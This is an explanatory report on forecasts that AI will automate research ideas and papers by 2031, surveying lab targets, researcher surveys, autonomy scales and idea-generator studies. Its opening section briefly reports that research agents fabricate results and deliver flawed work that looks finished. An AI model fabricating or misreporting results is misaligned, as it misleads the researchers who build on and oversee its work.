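# Forecasts that AI will produce research ideas and papers, and how to test them within five years

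## What counts as AI producing a research idea or a paper

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft manuscripts. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that do all of these steps in sequence to produce a complete paper. Most of these systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests with text or code. Forecasts about these systems concern how soon they will propose questions that scientists want to pursue, or write papers that scientists accept, and how much human help they will need. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, because its experiments run on computers and an AI system can carry them out without a laboratory.

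People disagree about such forecasts partly because they use the same words to mean different things. If a paper is only a document with an abstract, a results table and references, the forecast came true some time ago. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that one system, The AI Scientist, wrote papers for about $15 each and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They also report that even the best models fabricate results and overlook errors, and that AI can often generate plausible work faster than it can show the work to be correct. A forecast is more informative when it is about usable output, meaning output good enough for a competent researcher to act on or build on, as judged by a test stated in advance.

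### The stages of a research project

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs down into tasks. Their standard source for the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry closest to an AI researcher includes items as vague as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". The research organisation Epoch AI therefore made its own list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which groups more than sixty tasks that people do at the leading AI companies into six phases. OpenAI adopted the scheme to sort the work its researchers hand to AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, labels the phases decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

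A small invented project shows what happens in each. A researcher suspects that a language model would get better at arithmetic word problems if its training problems were ordered from easy to hard instead of shuffled.

Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and computers. The researcher has four other hunches and a fixed share of her team's machines, and she picks the hunch that order might matter. In the design phase, she turns it into a plan: train two copies of the same model on the same 50,000 problems, one copy on the shuffled set and one on the sorted set, then test both on 1,000 problems that neither has seen. A research idea is a question or hypothesis together with a plan specific enough for someone else to carry out, so her hunch becomes a research idea only in this phase.

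Building means writing the training code and preparing the data, including labelling every problem by difficulty. Running means starting the training, watching the logs and restarting after a crash. Then she has to analyze the results. Say the sorted copy gets 64% of the test problems right and the shuffled copy 61%. The gap could be luck. It could also arise because the sorted copy practised the hard problems most recently, which she can check by training a third copy on shuffled problems followed by a block of hard ones. A suggested experiment can therefore arise during design or during analysis, and in analysis it has to respond to results nobody had when the project began.

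Communication covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. Inside a company, the product may be a memo. For forecasts about papers, it is the draft, meaning a complete manuscript with results that nobody outside the project has yet judged. OpenAI's short version of the list has no separate phase for outside review, but Kong and colleagues, who describe academic research, count peer review and the authors' reply as separate stages. They also stress that the stages loop, since a reviewer can send the researcher back to run more experiments, and that early errors carry into later stages. If the difficulty labels are wrong, everything after them is wrong too, though the draft may read just as well.

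The phases differ greatly in how much time they take and how much depends on them. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports from interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers that high-level planning takes few hours but is crucial to whether a project is productive, while coding and debugging take many hours and seem easier to automate. AI could therefore take over most of the working week without supplying any of the ideas. OpenAI's September post is consistent with this, since high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's AI systems write. But this is weak evidence because OpenAI measured the volume of text, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

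Asking people where the ideas came from is more direct. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Staff who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage, said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. These are recollections by employees of the company that sells Codex, but unlike most published figures, they separate the origin of an idea from the work of carrying it out.

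### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot train anything. To run the word-problem experiment, it needs software that passes it the goal, executes the commands it writes on a real machine, feeds back the output or error message, and repeats this until the work is done or the budget runs out. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, its instructions and some form of memory. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which works through many steps by itself with tools such as a code editor and a web browser. Owen's 2024 description has the same parts, plus planning modules that break a task into smaller ones.

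Claims about what AI can do in research are nearly always about a model in a particular scaffold. Kong and colleagues conclude from the systems they surveyed that how a scaffold coordinates the work, tracks where evidence came from and returns feedback may matter as much as the size of the model. A forecaster who names only the model leaves out something the result depends on.

### Tests of usability

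An idea counts if a competent researcher would spend a month on it. The word-problem project would take about that long, and another project would have to wait. Scores out of ten are easier to collect, but raters lose nothing by being generous, and Kong and colleagues warn that ideas that look promising on paper often weaken once someone implements them. The researcher has to decide before the result is known, so the word-problem idea may still have been worth the month even if order turns out to make no difference. Choosing among ideas can be tested separately from having them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts did.

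For a suggested experiment, the test is whether the result would change what one believes, and here a little arithmetic helps. Suppose the researcher gives her hypothesis a 40% chance of being true. An agent suggests training one copy in each order and seeing which wins. Training involves chance, so suppose the sorted copy would win 60% of such contests if the hypothesis is true and 50% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a win for the sorted copy moves her to

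(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44,

and a loss moves her to about 0.35. She has spent the computer time and believes roughly what she believed before. Now suppose the agent suggests ten copies in each order, and that a clear gap would then appear 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A clear gap takes her to 92%, and no gap takes her to 7%. Both suggestions sound sensible in a sentence, but only the one with ten copies is worth the electricity.

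A draft is usable if a reviewer would accept it, so whoever applies the test has to specify which reviewer. Kong and colleagues note that reviews written by AI can be coherent but still lenient or open to manipulation, so passing an AI review is not equivalent to satisfying three specialists at a leading conference. In their survey of work up to June 2026, they conclude that systems working from start to finish without people had not yet consistently met the acceptance standards of major venues.

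Another question is whether the result is true. The obvious check is to rerun the work, which AI has become good at. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports results on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproduction catches only some faults. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run smoothly while implementing the wrong algorithm. If the agent's sorting function ordered the word problems by length instead of difficulty, anyone who reran the code would get the same three-point gain, but it would not support the paper's claim about difficulty.

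An output can pass one of these tests and fail another. Reviewers accept some papers whose results later turn out to be wrong, and many true results are not worth a month of anyone's time. A forecast that "AI will do publishable research" does not specify which test the AI must pass.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much of the work people did is separate from how good the work is. At the lowest level of AI involvement, the researcher leads the work and AI assists, for example by finding a bug or proposing a control. At the next level, AI does a set task under the researcher's direction. For example, she gives it the plan for the word-problem experiment and gets back trained models and a table of scores. At the highest level, AI chooses the question and delivers the paper.

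Epoch AI uses a finer scale and rates each of its sixty-odd tasks from 0 to 5. The two line up roughly as follows.

| Epoch AI's rating | What AI does in the task | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | None |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | AI assists |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts; a person drives and reviews everything | AI assists |
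| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close human direction | Set task under direction |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | Set task under direction |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI chooses the question and delivers the paper, if the rating holds in every phase |

The condition in the last row is easy to miss. An agent that monitors training runs overnight while everyone is asleep would score a 5 for monitoring, even though it chose no research question.

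In September 2026, Anthropic proposed an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index is built on Epoch AI's scale. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic itself rates this as level 4. The figure doesn't mean that Claude thinks up a quarter of the company's research projects, which would be level 5, where the share is zero. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quoted the company as saying that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset of AI R&D work".

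OpenAI's "automated research intern" does directed work. The company announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had one, which it defines as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the November instalment of *Research acceleration*, the company says that agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but people set those tasks too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. When an agent's work needs that much repair, its role is closer to assisting.

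OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but on one reading even this goal falls short of the highest degree. *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* (The Decoder, March 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki expects something like "a whole research lab in a data center", with people in charge and setting the goals. At the time, he was letting AI do experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding, but he would not yet let it design a complex system. If OpenAI announces success in 2028, a forecaster who wrote "AI chooses its own research questions" and one who wrote "AI does a whole project on request" may have to grade the announcement differently.

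The same questions apply to papers. When someone reports that an AI wrote a paper that passed review, we want to know who chose the topic, how many other manuscripts the system produced before a person picked this one, and who fixed the errors.

### Why a five-year limit

Nobody will be able to check long-range forecasts of automated research soon. In one survey that Owen cites, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, though individual answers ranged from years to centuries. Owen adds that the dates changed with the wording of the question, so they are not robust. Funding agencies, universities and governments that might want to use such a forecast will have made their decisions by 2044.

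A short-horizon forecast is one that comes due within five years of being made, so people can find out who was right while the knowledge is still useful. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026, eleven months away, for the company's AI research intern, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The grading was weak because OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the verdict itself. A checkable forecast therefore also needs resolution criteria, a written rule for what counts and who decides.

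The five-year limit has a drawback. The event people care about most, an agent that picks a good question and delivers a sound paper with nobody steering, may not happen by 2031, and we would learn little from that alone. If one forecaster had given it a 10% chance and another 35%, neither would have made an obvious mistake. If they had also forecast a dozen smaller events due in 2027, 2028 and 2029, we could have started comparing their accuracy years earlier. Those forecasts could cover how often researchers adopt an agent's ideas in a blind comparison, or how many of its results survive an independent check.

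Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 commentary, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research is heading. It notes that the public depends on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and calls for better access to indicators of progress.

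Choosing indicators is harder. Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators, signs that automation could come, and pair them with records of what happens in practice, such as how researchers spend their time. They hold that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Epoch AI worries that forecasters extend whichever trend is easiest to extrapolate, such as the growth of computing power, and end up predicting something other than research. It proposes measuring the share of tasks that AI has taken over, but this measure is subjective for now and is based on how people work today. For example, AI agents may never need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share them in other ways. An intermediate measure based on that task could stay at zero even as AI takes over the research.

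## What researchers, laboratories and forecasters expect by 2031

Published forecasts of when AI research will be automated range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about how quickly AI is improving, and partly because they were predicting different events, from an AI that writes all of a company's code to one that runs its own research programme. Forecasts also go out of date quickly, and the largest surveys were done before most researchers used coding agents every day.

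### Eight interviews in 2024

Owen asked his eight interviewees how much of their own work AI would automate over the next five years, so their forecasts run to August 2029. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. The sample is large enough to show how opinions differ but not how common each one was.

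They all agreed that automation up to 2029 would centre on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

The eight participants disagreed about how much AI would automate. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which could do half or more of their current work. Four expected AI assistants to improve but to do few tasks entirely by themselves. The remaining two thought AI would help with routine programming but make little difference to research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Even a 50% gain in output per hour would cut the time needed for the same work by only a third. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence in their predictions.

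The participants named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long material, deep reasoning, and novelty. They worried that inspecting an unreliable agent's work could use up the time the agent saved. By deep reasoning they meant, for example, foreseeing how one design decision will affect other parts of a project. Novelty was a problem because models do badly on tasks unlike those in their training data, which leaves out much of what researchers know. One participant said that much of the work was dealing with trouble in large computing clusters, which a typical paper doesn't mention. Another doubted that automating the code would help with truly new work at all, because researchers who write the code themselves notice the decisions they will need to remember when something breaks.

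Two years on, the two optimists seem to have been the most accurate about implementation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and add that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. But these figures measure activity, and the worry about reliability was justified. In the six months to mid-August, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

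The forecast on which all eight agreed has almost three years left to run. It has mostly held so far, since OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. AI has improved somewhat at choosing the next step in a project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark of research decisions made by Anthropic's Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. The result comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in Claude. Choosing a good next step in an existing project is also easier than thinking of the project.

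### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

OpenAI has set the most definite date, March 2028, for systems capable of more advanced AI research. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company expected to have them by then, The Information reported, on the October 2025 livestream where OpenAI also gave the deadline for its research intern. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reports that Pachocki described the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. OpenAI planned to improve its algorithms, extend the length of tasks its models could handle beyond about five hours, and let them use far more computing power on a single problem, perhaps that of a whole data centre.

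In September 2026, OpenAI described the goal as an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) described the same goal as a system that could set its own research questions. The goal is a forecast about ideas only under Fortune's description.

A target is also weaker evidence than a forecast with a stated probability, and OpenAI did not say how likely it was to meet the date. It had reasons to sound confident, because it announced the goal on the day it completed its corporate restructuring and had about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments to finance.

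In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI system powerful enough to build its own successor autonomously existing by the end of 2028. The Decoder reports that he gave about 30% for 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the 60% estimate under the best evidence for acceleration, which seems generous for one well-informed person's opinion. Clark's forecast is about what a system could do, so it could come true even if the company that had such a system chose not to let it work alone.

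Clark and Pachocki are also among the 22 authors of the September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, along with the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They give no specific date for this, but write that some "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028. They attach no probability to that estimate. Clark and Pachocki had already named 2028 separately, so the paper is not a third independent forecast for that year.

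The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model with separate stages for coding and for research taste, which is judgement about what research is worth doing. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. The group attributed the change largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

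The group's dates have moved a good deal. In January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By August he had moved it to the end of 2029. In mid-2026 the group's estimates moved slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. These revisions show forecasters responding to evidence, but plans based on Kokotajlo's August 2025 date and on the group's November 2026 update would target dates two years or more apart.

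### Surveys with later dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports what 2,778 researchers predicted in October 2023. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey is part of a series that the organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016. One milestone in the 2023 round was for an AI to receive a one-sentence description of a machine-learning research question, carry out a study that informs the answer, and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, all without further human help.

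Respondents estimated when this would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system within a year if it chose to. They gave 33 of the survey's 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible by 2033, and the paper task appears to be among the other six. A chart that orders the milestones by date places it before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI even odds by 2047, so the date for the paper task seems to fall between 2033 and 2047.

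Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when AI would be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. In the same chart, their forecast falls after the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Taken literally, this makes little sense, since a machine that does every task better than people can also do an AI researcher's tasks. The gap is even larger for all occupations. Respondents gave a 50% chance that these would be automated by 2116, almost seventy years after they expected machines to do all tasks.

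The form of the question matters almost as much. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others estimated the chance of HLMI by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. AI Impacts also reports that the expected date for automating the AI researcher's job moved 25 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because the answers depend so much on the wording and the survey year, the surveys are better evidence that researchers disagree than that any particular date is right.

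The forecast dates have kept getting earlier. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey drew its sample. These researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have a stake in how those systems are perceived.

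The 2023 respondents' median date for HLMI was 2047, but they also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, even though HLMI covers surgery and housework as well as research. Clark's 30% for 2027 is for a narrower event and was made after two and a half more years of progress. The two forecasts are therefore closer than the twenty-year gap between their headline dates suggests.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could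 write excellent machine-learning papers for years before it met that standard in law, accounting and management.

In an earlier round, the institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that included AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario matched reality best. The institute first presented this forecast of the panel's opinions as the chance of the scenario itself, then changed its report after readers pointed this out.

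In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. They put the chance at 8–20%, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Effective compute is the computing power behind AI systems, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a tripling of its growth rate would mean that AI progress had sped up sharply.

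In the most recent poll, researchers also disagreed about whether AI can already accelerate its own research and development with little human intervention. The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026 when AI would be able to do this. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26.2% thought it already could, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% thought it never would. This was a small online sample, so the exact shares mean little.

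### Why the dates differ

People with early dates mostly extend a trend. In 2023, AI agents could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the best agents now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. Some simple arithmetic shows how this leads to 2028. Suppose that in September 2026 agents can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. A three-month project is about 500 working hours, or five doublings away:

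16 × 2⁵ = 512 hours, reached after 5 × 4 = 20 months, in May 2028.

If the length doubles every seven months instead, the date becomes August 2029. A sceptic might count only tasks that agents finish without help and start from four hours. This adds two doublings, which at seven months each move the date to October 2030. All these dates fall before 2031, so anyone who expects no automated three-month projects by then must believe that the trend will slow considerably or that task length is a poor measure of what makes research hard.

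Task length is probably a poor measure of AI's ability to do research. A three-month project contains many hours of work that an agent could do today, along with a few decisions on which everything else depends. Evaluators need tasks with a clear right answer to measure a trend in task length, but there is rarely a clear right answer when choosing a research question, and a bad choice may only become apparent at the end of the project.

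Judgement can also limit the overall pace when AI is fast at everything else. In Owen's interviews, some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to implement experiments and fix errors might handle the tasks that fill half of their hours. Even if agents did those tasks instantly, a researcher would still have to do the rest, so she would work at most twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, she would have to hand over 90% of her hours, including much of the planning and analysis. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its staff's effort and become the important bottlenecks. One of Owen's participants warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

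The strongest counterargument is that models may be able to learn judgement too. They have improved quickly at mathematics and coding by making many attempts and learning from those that succeed. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that agents can learn in a similar way in AI research, by testing a change and seeing whether it helps. This works well for improving an existing training method, where an experiment may give a score within hours. Judging whether an unfamiliar question deserves three months of work is harder to learn this way, because each attempt takes much longer and there is no agreed score for whether the question was interesting.

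Researchers also disagree about whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. More than half in the Cybernews poll thought it does, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) puts the share at 69.6% for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts. If they are right, today's trend alone will not bring AI to general human ability. AI could still produce useful research ideas by 2031, because most published papers make modest changes to known methods, and a system that proposed good changes of this kind would be valuable.

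Limited computing power could hold back even an AI with excellent ideas, because testing those ideas requires experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on this constraint mixed. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, computing power is less of a constraint. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much AI agents contributed.

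A separate episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce there. In August, new security rules restricted experiments on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra. Over the next week, the computing power allotted to those experiments fell by 59.2%, but extra experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. A laboratory that has room to test only five ideas gains little from an agent that suggests a hundred plausible ones, and would gain much more from one that could pick the best five.

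Some forecasters expect progress to speed up once AI does all AI research. Better AI would then act as a larger workforce, which would build better AI still. Against this, new improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, r. In a simple version of the model, the quality of AI software, A, depends on all the research effort so far, R, as A = Rʳ, and new effort arrives in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes

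2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer than the last, and progress fades. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the simple model, each doubling would then take about 11% to 28% less time than the last.

These estimates come from limited data, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power. It also starts when AI already does all the research, including coming up with the ideas. The model may therefore be useful for exploring what happens after AI learns to choose good research questions, but it is not evidence that AI will learn this by 2031.

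In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so past accuracy does not yet favour either group.

### Which forecasts concern ideas

Several prominent forecasts are about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, based on answers from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, although a reader noted that the score was five problems out of fifteen. The miss is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in coding, but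 it is weaker evidence about research ideas, because coding problems come with a stated question and tests for checking the answer.

The main forecasts can be compared by asking where the research question comes from.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Source of the research question |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | All of a leading company's coding | People |
| Forecasting Research Institute, coding test | Solve hard programming problems | The test |
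| Grace and colleagues, machine-learning paper | Do the study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept | A person, in one sentence |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues, mid-2028 | Complete months-long research projects | Not specified |
| OpenAI, March 2028 | Advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision | People, or AI on Fortune's description |
| Clark, end of 2028 | Build its own successor autonomously | AI, if the successor needs new ideas |
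| Grace and colleagues, mathematics | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | AI |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researcher's job | Everything an AI researcher does | AI |

Survey respondents gave late dates to the two milestones that definitely require AI to find its own questions. They placed publishable theorems slightly after the machine-learning paper, and the AI researcher's job after high-level machine intelligence. Clark's forecast comes closest to a numerical probability of original research by AI before 2031, but the event he forecasts could happen without much originality. An agent could do a great deal of AI research and build a stronger successor by applying more computing power and better engineering to a known method, without proposing a question that a researcher elsewhere would want to pursue.

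## How AI systems generate research ideas, and how the ideas are judged

The most informative evidence on whether AI can produce good research ideas comes from a group at Stanford University. In 2024, the group built an idea generator and asked experts to rate its ideas alongside ideas from human researchers. It then paid other researchers to carry out some ideas of each kind.

### How a generator works

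*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes an idea generator that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. All its ideas concern prompting, the study of how to word requests to a language model to get better answers. Prompting projects need little computing hardware, and a few have greatly influenced the field. Si and colleagues set seven topics for the ideas, including coding, mathematics and factual accuracy.

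The generator starts by collecting papers on each topic. The model sends requests to Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature, to search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch the papers it cites. The model chooses each request based on earlier results and stops searching at 120 papers. It then scores each paper from 1 to 10 based on whether the paper is relevant, reports experiments and could inspire a new project.

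Next, the model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Each request contains six examples of well-formed ideas and the titles and abstracts of ten papers that the software draws at random from the highest-scoring ones. It also includes the titles of all the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction of the ideas to be good, so they generated as many as they could and searched for the best.

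The instruction not to repeat ideas mostly failed. To find duplicates, a second program turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each pair of lists was. Si and colleagues counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after they removed duplicates. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating another 4,000 would have added little.

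The last step is to rank the remaining ideas. Si and colleagues found that models were bad at predicting the score reviewers would give a paper but better at choosing between two papers. They tested this on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, after rewriting them as project proposals. When Claude was given one accepted and one rejected submission, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator therefore runs a tournament. In each of five rounds, it pairs ideas that have a similar number of points, and the one Claude picks gains a point. The generator then outputs the ideas with the most points.

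Si also chose the 49 best ideas from the same pool by hand, and only 17 of them were among the model's choices.

### Newer generators

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares 35 research agents and describes how they have moved beyond writing an idea in one go. Many now revise an idea after another model criticises it or after seeing the results of their own experiments. Some organise the literature, for instance by arranging papers in the order the field developed. Others keep several versions of an idea and extend the most promising. Li and Chen object that nearly all of these agents keep only the latest text of an idea and discard the reasons for each change, which a researcher would use to decide what to try next.

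*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A gap finder reads closely related papers and looks for a weakness they share. An innovator searches other fields for a method that overcame a similar difficulty, and a report writer turns the result into a full proposal, with predictions that could prove it wrong. Liu and colleagues give web search as an example of an idea that transfers. Search engines save time by quickly fetching a rough shortlist and carefully ranking only the results on it. The same two stages speed up recommender systems.

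The three agents search a collection of 2.77 million ideas that Liu and colleagues extracted from published papers. They learned their roles through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. Three equal parts make up most of the score: an AI judge's rating of the output, how closely the output matches the approach in a real 2026 paper on the same problem, and how much its citations overlap with that paper's.

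IdeaScientist scored 74.6 out of 100 on 277 problems from papers that the agents had not seen. The best rival system running on the same language model scored 60.6. An AI judge gave these scores, but human annotators also preferred IdeaScientist to the rival systems in a blind comparison on 50 of the problems. Its lead in that comparison was statistically significant over every rival except DeepScientist.

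Searching other fields raised the proposals' score for novelty within their own field from 36.3 to 67.0. Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which a model derived its own solutions from closely related work and the judge then scored how much the proposal differed from them. On that test, the score rose only from 33.5 to 35.7. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from importing methods that the field had not used, and much less from ideas that a model could not derive from closely related work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study cannot show whether they work.

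### Experts rate the ideas

Si and colleagues compared their 2024 idea generator with people. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best. The generator supplied 49 ideas on the same mix of topics, and Si picked a third group of 49 by hand from the generator's ideas. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that tone would not reveal the source. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

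Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. This difference was significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared each reviewer's own scores for the two groups. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement, but that difference was no longer significant when the reviews of each idea were averaged. There was no significant difference in feasibility or in overall score, which was 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ones. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand scored higher overall, at 5.34, which suggests that the generator produced some good ideas but was poor at identifying them.

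The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the best of several thousand AI ideas with one fairly ordinary idea from each researcher. This is a reasonable comparison for someone deciding whether to use the generator, but it doesn't show that the AI is more creative than the researchers at their best.

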